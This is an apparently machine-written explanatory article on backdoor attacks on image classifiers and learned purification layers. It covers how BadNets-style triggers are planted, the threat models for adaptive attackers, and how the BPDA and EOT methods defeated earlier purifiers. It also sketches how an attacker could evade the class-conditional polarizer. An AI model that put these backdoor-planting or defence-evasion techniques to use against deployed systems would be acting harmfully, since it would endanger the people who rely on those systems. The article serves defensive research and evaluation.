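# Will learned purification layers survive attackers who know they exist?

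## Backdoors, purifiers and what an attacker can know

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a trained machine-learning model that appears only when an input has a particular pattern or transformation, called the trigger. On every other input, the model works as its owner expects. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. The attacker usually picks a target label and wants the model to give that label to any picture with the trigger, whatever the picture shows. People often download models and datasets from strangers or pay someone else to do the training, and each of these practices gives an attacker a chance to plant a backdoor.

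A purifier is a module meant to remove harmful content from an input, or from the signals inside the network, before the model uses it. Some purifiers are small trained layers that a defender adds to a network without changing its original weights. An attacker who expects such a layer can design an attack to evade it, and how well the layer works against such an attack is an open question.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

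Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) first demonstrated a backdoor attack in *BadNets*. One of their test cases was a traffic-sign classifier, with a dataset of 8,612 images of US stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They copied some stop-sign images, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, labelled the copies "speed limit" and trained the network on the mixture. The network learned to classify signs and to treat a yellow square as indicating a speed limit. To test this outside the dataset, they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

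Two numbers describe how well such an attack works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target label; here it was 90.3%. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly. It averaged 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network that Gu and colleagues trained honestly. In symbols, if f is the model, x a picture, y its true label, T(x) the same picture with the trigger added and t the target label, then

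$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = t].$$

The attacker needs both to be high. A buyer who tests the model on their own pictures sees only the clean accuracy, because none of those pictures has the square on it, and a gap of 0.7 points is unlikely to worry anyone.

A third number, robust accuracy, matters for a purifier. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, also reports this number, which is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true label. A module that scrambled every triggered picture beyond recognition could bring the attack success rate close to zero, but its robust accuracy would be low, and the car would still have no signal to stop.

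Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, each only 32 by 32 pixels. In the *BackdoorBench* tests, a standard network trained normally reaches 93.65% clean accuracy on it. A typical trigger, used in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021), is a checkerboard of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner, with "plane" as the target label. The attacker also chooses how much of the training set to poison. In *Neural Polarizer*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) measured a patch attack of this kind before applying any defence. With 5% of the images poisoned, the attack success rate was 89.52% and clean accuracy was 92.35%. At 10% the figures were 93.79% and 91.82%, and at 40% they were 97.78% and 86.16%. Poisoning more images made the trigger more reliable but reduced clean accuracy, though the loss was small at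 the lower ratios.

Poisoning the data requires the least from an attacker, who only has to get bad samples into a dataset that someone else will train on. The attacker can leave the labels correct, which makes the samples harder to spot. An attacker who runs the training can also change the learning rate or the batch size, as Gu and colleagues sometimes had to, or optimise the trigger and the model's weights together.

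An attacker can also edit the weights directly. In the traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present, and they multiplied the input weights of those neurons by 20. Then, acting as the victim would, they retrained the last layers to read Swedish signs. The backdoor survived the retraining, and the edit made it stronger, lowering accuracy on triggered images to 45.1%, compared with 61.6% without the edit. Clean accuracy also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%. More recent attacks need far smaller edits. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that plants a backdoor by flipping a single bit of a deployed model.

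Triggers have also become more varied. The same survey covers faint patterns blended into the whole picture, everyday objects such as glasses, slight geometric warps, and triggers that a second network computes separately for each image. A defender who trains a purifier does not know which of these to expect.

### Adversarial examples, gradients and PGD

An adversarial example is an input that someone alters at inference time so that the model gets it wrong. The model itself need not have been tampered with. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the usual formal definition, in which an altered input x′ counts if the model misclassifies it and its distance from the original x is at most a small limit ε. For images, this often means that no pixel may change by more than ε.

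Both kinds of attack can end with a sticker on a stop sign, so they are easy to confuse. Before *BadNets*, Evtimov and colleagues computed sticker patterns that fooled a sign classifier nobody had tampered with, but they had to use whatever pattern the computation produced. A backdoor attacker tampers with the classifier during training and can then choose any sticker, including a plain yellow one that would not attract attention, but this requires more access. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

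Gu and colleagues regarded adversarial examples as bugs in models without backdoors. They expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone fixed those bugs, because neural networks are designed to detect features of their input and act on them. Abbasi and colleagues describe an attack that combines backdoors with adversarial examples, in which a poisoned model shows its hidden behaviour only when the input contains a specially computed perturbation.

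The standard way to find adversarial examples uses gradients. A classifier's loss measures how wrong its output is for a given picture and label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would change if that value went up slightly. Ordinary training uses gradients with respect to the weights to adjust them and lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise it.

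The simplest attack of this type takes one step: it shifts every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. As *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts, this turned out to underestimate how vulnerable models are. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues proposed, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. After each step it moves the picture back inside the allowed region if it has strayed out, which is the "projection" in the name. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) writes the rule in this form:

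$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x^t} J(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here J is the loss, θ the weights, α the step size, and Π the projection back into the region B, which contains every picture within ε of the original. Suppose a pixel may move by at most 8 brightness levels and each step moves it by 2. After four steps in one direction, the pixel reaches the limit. A fifth would move it 10 levels from its original value, so the projection brings it back to 8. A targeted version lowers the loss for a label the attacker chooses instead of raising the loss for the true label.

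Madry and colleagues started PGD from many random points and kept reaching similarly high losses. They concluded that no attack using gradients alone would do much better, and PGD has been the default test ever since. Their conclusion covers only perturbations inside the allowed region, which excludes backdoor triggers such as a bright patch in the corner of a picture, because the patch far exceeds a small per-pixel limit. PGD also needs informative gradients, and some defences have obfuscated gradients, which don't lead it to successful attacks even when those exist.

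### Purifiers and other defences

*Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a third party publishes either the model or the dataset. Its defender has the backdoored model and a limited number of clean images, but does not know the trigger or the target label. In CIFAR-10 experiments, the clean set is often 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images.

Purifiers differ in where they act:

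- Input purifiers rewrite the picture before the model receives it, for instance by adding noise and having a generative model redraw the image.
- Feature purifiers work further in, on the arrays of numbers that one layer passes to the next. The neural polarizer, a trained linear layer that a defender inserts between two existing layers, belongs here.
- Activation-range purifiers limit or reshape the values that neurons can put out, on the theory that a trigger pushes those values away from their usual distribution. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) is an example.

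Many other defences change the model itself. Fine-tuning continues training on clean images in the hope that the backdoor fades, and pruning deletes the neurons that seem to carry it. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* describes a pruning method, though it uses the word "purifies". Wu and colleagues group the neural polarizer with pruning because both alter the network's structure. The difference between these defences and purifiers matters to an attacker, because pruning and fine-tuning try to remove the backdoor from the weights, while a purifier leaves the weights unchanged. It therefore protects the model only as long as it stops every signal that could trigger the backdoor.

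Detectors have a less demanding task than purifiers, because the system can refuse to answer when a detector flags a suspicious picture. A purifier has to pass the picture on in a form that the model will still label correctly. One detector, TeCo, corrupts an incoming picture in several controlled ways and checks whether the model's predictions stay consistent.

### What the attacker knows

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. That knowledge can mean several things, and results against one kind of attacker are often a poor guide to results against another.

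| The attacker... | Has | Can therefore |
|---|---|---|
| is unaware of the defence | the planted trigger | use that trigger and hope |
| knows the method | a published description of the purifier | choose a type of trigger that the method handles badly |
| knows the method and its settings | also the position of the layer, the training procedure and the limits on perturbations | train a copy of the purifier and practise on it |
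| holds the finished defended model | every weight, including the purifier's | compute gradients through the purifier and search for inputs that get past it |
| can only send queries | the model's answers | search by trial and error |

The top four rows are ordered by how much the attacker knows. Query access is separate, because an attacker who can only send queries may still have read the paper that describes the defence. Other authors use broader categories. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) has three levels: zero knowledge, limited knowledge (the attacker knows the scheme and how the defender trained it, but does not have the trained detector) and perfect knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues use the terms white-box, gray-box and black-box for full, partial and minimal knowledge of the system, and they count adaptive attacks as white-box.

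Carlini and colleagues think that the unaware attacker is hardly worth studying. Resisting one is, in their words, "an absolute bare-minimum", and gives no reason to expect that a defence will hold against anyone better informed. They rely on Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that defenders should assume the enemy knows how the system works and keep secret only something small, like a key. That secret should be easy to replace if it leaks, and nobody should be able to work it out by querying the system. A purifier's trained weights might be easy to replace, since a small layer takes little compute to retrain, but a defender would have to show that attackers couldn't work them out through queries.

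With backdoors, the attacker often starts with some knowledge of the defended system. Someone who publishes a backdoored model has all of its original weights, because they made it. If the defender then applies a purifier from the literature with its default settings, the attacker lacks only the defender's clean images and the purifier's final weights, and still knows enough to train a good imitation of the purifier.

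### When the attacker can act

Timing matters as much as knowledge, and an attacker can act at three points. At poisoning time, the attacker picks the trigger and slips samples into a dataset, but somebody else does the training. At training time, the attacker controls the whole process, including the final weights, and can rehearse by putting an imitation of the expected purifier into the network and training until the backdoor works in spite of it. At both of these points, the attacker has to guess what the defender will do later, because the defender trains the purifier only after the model arrives.

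At inference time, the attacker acts after the purifier is in place. The simplest option is to present the original trigger. If that no longer works, an attacker who has the finished model, or can query it enough times, can search for a changed trigger that activates the backdoor again. This is called a reactivation attack. Attackers can also split the work between these moments. Abbasi and colleagues describe an attack in which the maker delivers a model that appears harmless but is prepared so that flipping one bit during deployment switches the backdoor on.

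## How a learned purification layer is trained and what it achieves

The neural polarizer is a purification layer that a defender can train in about a minute, without knowing the trigger or the target label. Zhu and colleagues named it after the optical polarizer, which lets through light waves of one orientation and blocks the others. In their view, a picture with a trigger still produces normal signals inside the network, but the trigger's signals dominate the output. A filter that blocked the trigger's signals and passed the rest would let the model predict the right label.

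### The layer and where it goes

The layers of an image classifier pass feature maps to one another. A feature map is a stack of grids, called channels, and each channel records how strongly the network has detected some pattern at each position in the picture. The polarizer takes in a feature map and puts out another of the same shape, so it fits between two existing layers. It consists of a 1×1 convolution followed by batch normalisation. The convolution works on one position at a time and replaces the channel values there with weighted sums of those same values. Batch normalisation then rescales and shifts each channel. If h is the list of channel values at one position, the finished layer computes

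$$g_\theta(h) = a \odot (Wh) + b$$

Here W is a square matrix of weights, a and b hold one scaling factor and one shift per channel, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and θ stands for all these parameters. The layer can turn a channel down or cancel one channel against another. Because the operation is linear, it applies the same transformation to every picture, whether or not a trigger is present.

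The layer starts training as the identity function, so its output equals its input. Every other weight in the network stays frozen. Most of the tests use PreAct-ResNet18, with the polarizer in the last of its four groups of layers. The feature map has 512 channels there, so W has about 262,000 entries, compared with roughly 11 million weights in the whole network. Zhu and colleagues argue that a defender with few clean images will struggle to adjust millions of weights in a way that removes the backdoor and keeps the model accurate.

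The polarizer's position in the network affects both clean accuracy and protection against attacks. On three other architectures, with four attacks each, a polarizer near the input cut clean accuracy from 87.95% to 53.74% on average. In the middle of the network, it preserved most of the accuracy but left an attack success rate of 40.61%. In the last position, the attack success rate was 3.19% and clean accuracy was 86.73%. Zhu and colleagues explain that small disturbances in early layers can destabilise the final output, while features in later layers are easier to separate.

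More elaborate layers did worse. Two stacked polarizers reduced the model's accuracy to chance in four of seven attacks, perhaps because 2,500 images are too few to train them. Zhu and colleagues also tried denoising layers from two defences against adversarial examples. With either one, attacks still succeeded about 67% of the time on average. Both layers have a residual connection, which adds the unfiltered signal back to the output and may let the backdoor through.

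### Training without the trigger

Suppose first that the defender knew the trigger Δ and the target label T. They could put the trigger on clean pictures and train the layer to undo its effect. Zhu and colleagues write three losses for this imaginary case. Let x be a clean picture, y its true label, x_Δ the same picture with the trigger, and s_k(x; θ) the probability that the model, with the polarizer in place, gives to class k. The losses are

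$$\begin{aligned}
L_{bn} &= -\log s_y(x;\theta) \\
L_{asr} &= -\log\left(1 - s_T(x_\Delta;\theta)\right) \\
L_{bce} &= -\log s_y(x_\Delta;\theta) - \log\left(1 - \max_{k \neq y} s_k(x_\Delta;\theta)\right)
\end{aligned}$$

L_bn is the ordinary cross-entropy training loss on clean pictures, and it protects clean accuracy. L_asr penalises any probability the model still assigns to the target label when the trigger is present. If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "speed limit" for a triggered stop sign, this loss is 2.30, and at a probability of 0.1 it is 0.11. L_asr doesn't penalise wrong labels other than "speed limit", so L_bce rewards the true label on the triggered picture and penalises the most probable wrong label.

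A real defender knows neither Δ nor T and has to estimate both. For each batch of 128 clean pictures, training goes through these steps:

1. Guess a target label. The defender runs each picture through the model with the current polarizer and picks the highest-scoring class apart from the true one. For a picture of a cat, this might be "dog".
2. Find a surrogate trigger. Targeted PGD alters the picture to make the model answer "dog", while keeping the total change within a budget.
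3. Update the layer. The defender puts the guessed label and the surrogate into the losses in place of T and Δ, then takes one gradient step on θ.

The next batch starts from the updated layer, so the guesses and surrogates change as training proceeds. Written as a single problem, the defender looks for

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_1 L_{bn}(x_i, y_i;\theta) + \lambda_2 L_{asr}(x_i, \delta_i^*, y_i';\theta) + \lambda_3 L_{bce}(x_i, y_i, \delta_i^*;\theta)$$

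$$\text{where } y_i' = \arg\max_{k \neq y_i} \hat f_k(x_i;\theta), \qquad \delta_i^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} L_{CE}\left(\hat f(x_i + \delta;\theta),\, y_i'\right)$$

N is the number of clean pictures, f̂ is the model with the polarizer in place, and f̂_k is its score for class k. δ* is the surrogate trigger, ρ is the budget, and L_CE is cross-entropy against the guessed label y′. The λ values, 1, 0.4 and 0.4, are the weights of the losses. Zhu and colleagues call the problem "bi-level" because the search for δ is nested inside the search for θ.

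The budget ρ limits the L2 norm of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. On CIFAR-10, ρ is 3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, PGD can change all 3,072 values by about 0.054 each, or about 14 of 255 brightness levels. Some real triggers exceed this budget. A white 3 by 3 square on a black corner changes 27 values by 1 each, so its L2 norm is about 5.2, and no surrogate within the budget could reproduce it.

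The method can still work if the trigger and the surrogate reach the target label through the same internal signals, because a layer that blocks those signals would stop both. Zhu and colleagues offer one measurement in support, from an example of the Blended attack, which faintly mixes a second picture into the whole image. Inside the backdoored model, the feature map for the targeted surrogate was 36.4 away from the map for the triggered picture, while the map for an untargeted perturbation was 93.84 away.

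Training runs for 50 epochs (passes over the clean images), with a five-epoch warm-up. It took 55 seconds on one graphics card for CIFAR-10 and about five and a half minutes for Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes.

### Results against standard attacks

Zhu and colleagues tested eight attacks with the default settings of *BackdoorBench*. On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training images poisoned and 5% clean data for the defender, they got these results, in per cent:

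| Attack | Trigger | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target | white square in a corner | 93.79 → 1.26 | 91.82 → 88.93 |
| BadNets, all classes as targets | the same square | 74.42 → 0.89 | 91.89 → 91.41 |
| Blended | a Hello Kitty picture mixed in at 20% | 99.76 → 0.41 | 93.69 → 91.18 |
| Input-Aware | a different pattern generated for each image | 98.35 → 0.11 | 94.03 → 89.57 |
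| LF | a smooth, low-frequency perturbation | 99.06 → 0.21 | 93.01 → 90.06 |
| SSBA | a faint pattern encoded separately into each image | 97.07 → 2.77 | 92.88 → 90.88 |
| Trojan | an optimised pattern | 99.99 → 6.51 | 93.47 → 92.37 |
| WaNet | a slight warp of the whole image | 98.90 → 0.80 | 92.80 → 91.57 |
| Average | | 95.17 → 1.62 | 92.95 → 90.75 |

For Blended, the preprint that Zhu and colleagues posted in June 2023 and some tables in the published paper give a figure of 97.71% before the defence. Both versions give 0.41% after it.

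The layer lowers clean accuracy by 2.2 points on average and by 4.5 points in the worst case, Input-Aware. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy fell further, from 56.47% to 50.54%, while attack success fell from 89.90% to 2.17%. Among the competing methods on CIFAR-10, fine-pruning kept clean accuracy at 92.51% but left an average attack success rate of 15.49%, while i-BAU left 6.11% and lowered clean accuracy to 88.95%. Fine-pruning deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean images and then retrains the network, and i-BAU retrains the whole network on adversarial perturbations.

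Zhu and colleagues don't report robust accuracy here or in their 2025 paper, although restoring the true label was one of the layer's stated aims.

The results also depend on how much of the training set the attacker poisoned. Against Blended, the polarizer left an attack success rate of 11.06% at 5% poisoning, 0.41% at 10%, 4.41% at 20%, 3.78% at 30% and 24.92% at 40%. Zhu and colleagues describe performance across poisoning rates as "notably stable", which fits WaNet (never above 2.19%) much better than Blended. Their main comparison used 10% poisoning, the rate at which the defence did best against Blended. With only 50 clean images, the defender still got BadNets down to 0.20%, but SSBA stayed at 8.97% and LF at 10.83%.

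Removing parts of the loss shows which results depend on the surrogate triggers. When Zhu and colleagues trained the layer on clean pictures alone, BadNets still fell to 1.18%, so success against a small patch is weak evidence for the rest of the method. Blended stayed at 99.63% and LF at 95.90%. Adding L_asr brought LF down to 0.80% but left Blended at 98.32%, and only the full loss brought both below 1%.

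The type of surrogate matters as well. With untargeted PGD, LF stayed at 17.24%, SSBA at 14.22% and Trojan at 11.43%, though clean accuracy was slightly higher. A single untargeted perturbation shared by all images did far worse, leaving LF at 75.42%. Zhu and colleagues also gave the defender the true target label, to measure how much having to guess it weakens the defense. With a separate perturbation for each image, Trojan then fell to 0.00% and average clean accuracy rose from 90.75% to 92.06%. But knowing the label did not always help. WaNet rose from 0.80% to 7.47%, and on a different network, VGG19, a defender who knew the label but used one shared perturbation left Input-Aware at 96.51%.

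### An independent evaluation

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) tested the polarizer and fifteen other defences under common conditions in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*. They combined eight attacks, three datasets, four network architectures and three poisoning rates into 288 scenarios. Each defender had 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class, drawn at random ten times. On CIFAR-10, this gave the defender at most 1,000 images and as few as 20, compared with the 2,500 in the polarizer's main results. They ran 122,236 experiments in all and also measured robust accuracy.

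The performance of the sixteen defences varied considerably from one setting to another. Most of the newer methods did not improve substantially on two early ones, either in overall performance or in consistency. This finding about the group doesn't settle where the polarizer ranks, but it is a reason to distrust averages from a single poisoning rate and a single amount of clean data. The attacks ran with default settings, so none was tailored to the defence it faced.

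Dunnett and colleagues also object to how the polarizer is trained. The defender uses the runner-up class as a stand-in for the target label, but Zhu and colleagues never measured how often the two are the same.

### The class-conditional version

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues reported that a wrong guess about the attacker's target label can make the defence fail. They trained polarizers on four kinds of surrogate for a model with the Trojan backdoor. When PGD aimed at the attacker's real target label, the attack's success rate fell steadily. When it always aimed at some other label, the backdoor survived. With random labels or untargeted perturbations, the success rate rose and fell during training. A likely reason is that a perturbation aimed at "dog" uses signals associated with dogs, and a layer that learns to block those signals may not stop the attacker's trigger from producing the label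 "plane".

Wrong guesses can't always make the defense fail, though. Random guesses on Tiny ImageNet would be right only one time in 199, yet the original polarizer reduced the average attack success rate there to 2.17%. Either the target label is the runner-up in a backdoored model more often than chance, or surrogates aimed at other labels also help against some triggers. Neither paper reports a measurement that would distinguish between these explanations.

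The new version reads the target label from the backdoored model's prediction instead of guessing it in advance. This works because a successful trigger makes the model predict that label. Each incoming picture therefore goes through the network twice. The first pass uses the original model without the filter to predict a label. The second pass uses a filter chosen or adjusted for that label and gives the final answer.

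During training, PGD now targets every class equally often instead of the runner-up. The filter for "plane" has to restore the true labels of pictures that PGD has pushed towards "plane". It must also let the model recognise real planes, because most of the pictures that reach it in normal use will be ordinary planes with no trigger.

Zhu and colleagues built this in three ways:

- The replicated version has a separate polarizer for every class. Training on Tiny ImageNet took more than eight hours, compared with seven to nine minutes for the others.
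- The embedding-based version has one filter for all classes and adds an extra channel to the feature map that encodes the predicted label. It uses two convolutions with a nonlinear step between them.
- The attention-based version uses the predicted label to compute how strongly to weight and mix the channels. These weights depend on the label alone, so for any given label the filter is still linear.

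The attention-based version did best overall. Across the seven single-target attacks on CIFAR-10, it reduced the average attack success rate to 0.46% and kept clean accuracy at 91.84%, compared with 1.72% and 90.65% for the original polarizer. The success rate of Trojan, the attack the original handled worst, fell from 6.51% to 0.01%. With less clean data, Trojan's success rate rose to 9.37% at 500 images and 20.70% at 250, but oddly fell to 2.02% at 50. Zhu and colleagues also prove two theorems about the class-conditional design, one of which assumes that the trigger fits inside the PGD budget.

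The two passes also make a simple detector, which flags a picture as suspicious if the answers with and without the filter differ. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, this caught 99.68% of triggered pictures and wrongly flagged 5.52% of clean ones. The best of four competing detectors caught 79.65% and wrongly flagged 8.28%. The false alarms would still be a burden where attacks are rare. If one picture in a thousand has a trigger, the system would flag about 55 clean pictures for each real attack. The detector also misses any trigger that gets past the filter, because both passes then return the target label.

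### Which attackers the layer has faced

The attacks in the table above all predate the polarizer, so their designers could not have accounted for it. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues ran one test with an attacker who knows the defence. This attacker plants the backdoor during adversarial training, which trains the model to label adversarial examples correctly. The defender's PGD search should then find less, because the model already resists small perturbations.

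The polarizer held up well in this test. It left attack success rates of 3.92% for Blended, 4.47% for Input-Aware, 4.89% for LF and 5.22% for SSBA, whereas i-BAU left LF unchanged at 94.30%. Zhu and colleagues call the increase over their earlier results slight, which is true in absolute terms, although LF rose from 0.21%. The attack also lowered the models' clean accuracy before any defence to between 84% and 86%, about eight or nine points below normal training, which a buyer might notice.

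This attacker knows the method but never practices against a copy of the polarizer, although the layer takes so little compute to train that the attacker could make many copies. A reactivation attack on the finished model would also take little compute. The defender's training code already includes most of what this attack needs, because the second step of training is a PGD search through the layer. The attacker would aim that search at the real target label and run it for more than the five steps used in training. Neither attack appears in the 2023 paper by Zhu and colleagues, its appendices, or the 2025 paper.

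In 2025, Zhu and colleagues tested ten attacks, including Adap-Blend ("adaptive blend"), which is designed to evade other defences that look for poisoned samples forming a separate cluster inside the network. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, its success rate fell from 79.31% to 2.34% with the original polarizer and to 0.00% with the attention-based version. On Tiny ImageNet, it fell from 83.04% to 5.21% and 0.00%, respectively. These results extend the range of triggers the layer is known to handle, but they don't show how well it works against an attacker who prepares for it.

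Such an attacker could exploit an assumption in the class-conditional design. Zhu and colleagues reason that a successful attack must make the backdoored model predict the target label, so the defender will always select the right filter. This is true of an attack on the undefended model, but an attack on the defended system only has to produce the target label on the second pass, after the filter is applied. The attacker could look for a picture that the original model labels "cat", so that the system selects the "cat" filter, and that the model labels "plane" once that filter is applied. The detector would flag the disagreement, but a system that only purifies would accept the answer. It is not known how easy such pictures are to find. Zhu and Wu published a reactivation attack on backdoor defences with Siyuan Liang in 2024. They cite it in the 2025 paper but do not run it against the polarizer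 there.

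## Obfuscated gradients and the purifiers they seemed to protect

Attacks designed to defeat a purifier have a longer history with adversarial examples than with backdoors. In 2017 and 2018, several groups published purifiers that seemed to withstand strong attacks, and other researchers broke them, often within six months. In some of the original tests, the attack had failed because its gradients were useless, and the designers took that failure as a sign that the defence was robust.

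### How a gradient attack can fail against a weak defence

If the gradient is zero, random or wrong, PGD's steps don't lead toward a successful input, even when one lies well within the allowed region. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) give the simple example of an undefended network whose final scores are rounded very finely. The rounding hardly changes any score, so nearly every adversarial example for the original network still works. But a rounded score stays constant under tiny changes to the picture, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives plain PGD no direction to step in. An attacker could remove the rounding, or change the picture by slightly larger amounts and compare the scores.

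Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, sorted the ways in which a defence can spoil gradients into three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because some operation in the defence has no useful slope. Bit-depth reduction, a purifier that Guo and colleagues tested, rounds every colour value to one of a few levels and has this effect.
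- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence is random. Xie and colleagues proposed a purifier that resizes each picture to a random size and then adds a random border of zeros. A gradient computed for one size and border may be a poor guide to the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation. The gradient of a chain is a product of the slopes of its stages, and a long product can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. PixelDefend, described below, rewrites the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture one after another. Multiplying 0.99 by itself 3,072 times gives about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

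A defence can have more than one of these problems at once, even if its designers didn't intend any of them. Later purifiers based on diffusion models, for example, combine randomness with long chains of computation.

### Running the purifier forwards and something simpler backwards

Athalye and colleagues' answer to shattered gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Let g be the purifier and L the classifier's loss on a purified picture u = g(x). By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker needs is

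$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) = \left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} \nabla_u L(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)} \approx \nabla_u L(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

The term ∂g/∂x holds the slopes of the purifier, and this is the part that breaks. But a purifier should return a picture close to the one it received, so it behaves roughly like the identity function, whose slope is 1. The approximation on the right puts that slope in place of the broken term. Each step of the attack then goes as follows:

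1. Run the current picture through the real purifier and the classifier.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the purified picture.
3. Treat this as the gradient with respect to the original picture, and take an ordinary PGD step on the original.

Suppose a picture has a single pixel, with a value of 0.58, and the purifier rounds it to the nearest tenth. The classifier computes the score 4u − 2.2 from the rounded value u and answers "stop" if the score is positive and "speed limit" if it is negative. The attacker may change the pixel by at most 0.05. Before any change, the purifier rounds 0.58 to 0.6, so the score is 0.2 and the answer is "stop". The true gradient is zero, because 0.57 and 0.59 also round to 0.6, so PGD doesn't change the pixel.

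With BPDA, the attacker multiplies the classifier's slope of 4 by the stand-in slope of 1. The result is positive, so lowering the pixel should lower the score. A step of 0.02 brings the pixel to 0.56, which the purifier still rounds to 0.6, so the score does not change. The approximate gradient is still 4, so the attacker takes another step. This brings the pixel to 0.54, which the purifier rounds to 0.5. The score drops to −0.2 and the answer changes to "speed limit". The total change to the pixel is 0.04, within the limit.

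The stand-in slope was wrong at every point along the way, where the rounding function is flat, but it was right on average because the rounded output rises by 0.1 for every 0.1 of input. With one pixel, the attacker could have tried both directions without any gradient, but 3,072 values have 2³⁰⁷² combinations of up and down.

Besides the identity function, any function with usable gradients can serve as the stand-in if it approximates the part it replaces closely enough. The attack may need more steps than usual because each step is slightly inaccurate. Athalye and colleagues also found that the real purifier has to stay in the forward pass. Against PixelDefend, the attack failed completely when it used the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes.

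### Averaging over the randomness

For random defences, Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation, or EOT, which Athalye had developed with others in 2017. The attacker looks for a picture that fools the classifier on average over the random choices. If t is a random transformation of the picture, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\left[L(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\nabla_x L(t(x))\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(t_i(x))$$

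At each step, the attacker draws n new transformations, computes the gradient for each, and moves the picture in the direction of the average. Quirks of individual draws tend to cancel out, leaving the direction that works for most of them.

Xie and colleagues tested their resizing purifier against an attack that used a small, fixed set of sizes and borders. It left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy on pictures it had originally got right. They dismissed an attack over many more random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran one with EOT and brought accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the picture wrong all ten times.

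Guo and colleagues' strongest purifiers were random and had no usable gradients. A classifier using them kept more than 60% accuracy in the original tests, but an attack combining BPDA and EOT reduced that to 0% at the smallest perturbation Guo and colleagues had considered.

### Four purifiers from 2017 and 2018

*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) builds on the observation that adversarial examples have low probability under a generative model. It uses PixelCNN, which assigns a probability to each possible value of a pixel given the pixels before it. The purifier goes through the picture in order and replaces each value with the most probable one within 16 brightness levels of the original. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the attacker knew the classifier's weights, ignored the purifier and could change each value by up to 8 levels. An ordinary classifier had 0% accuracy without the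 purifier and 46% with it. The 70% reported in the abstract is for a version that also used adversarial training.

Song and colleagues did try to attack the purifier and classifier together, but the gradients vanished. The attack took about ten hours for 100 pictures and returned them unchanged. They gave this as one reason for thinking that successful inputs are hard to find, though they also promised to release their code and invited others to try. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid backpropagating through the purifier's long chain of computations, and accuracy fell to 9%. They also reject computation time as an argument for a defence, since if two defences are equally weak, the one that takes longer to attack is no more robust.

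*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) had a similar aim. It trains a generator G, a network that turns a short list of random numbers z into a realistic picture. To purify an input x, the defence uses gradient descent from several random starting points to search for the z that makes G(z) as close as possible to x, then classifies G(z) instead of x. Samangouei and colleagues expected this search to make gradient attacks difficult. In their own white-box test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, an attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation fooled the most vulnerable model 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%.

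An unlimited attacker could replace a 3 with a 7, so these low rates suggest a broken attack. Athalye and colleagues first attacked an idealised Defense-GAN that always finds the closest picture G can produce. They searched over z, rather than changing pixels directly, for a picture that G could produce, that looked like the original and that the classifier got wrong. An ideal purifier would return such a picture unchanged. The search always succeeded, and the changes were about 1.46 times as large as those needed against an unprotected classifier.

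These pictures did not fool the real Defense-GAN, though, because its imperfect search altered them slightly. With BPDA, Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 55%. Part of that remaining accuracy came from the search's errors, so a more accurate search might have made Defense-GAN easier to break.

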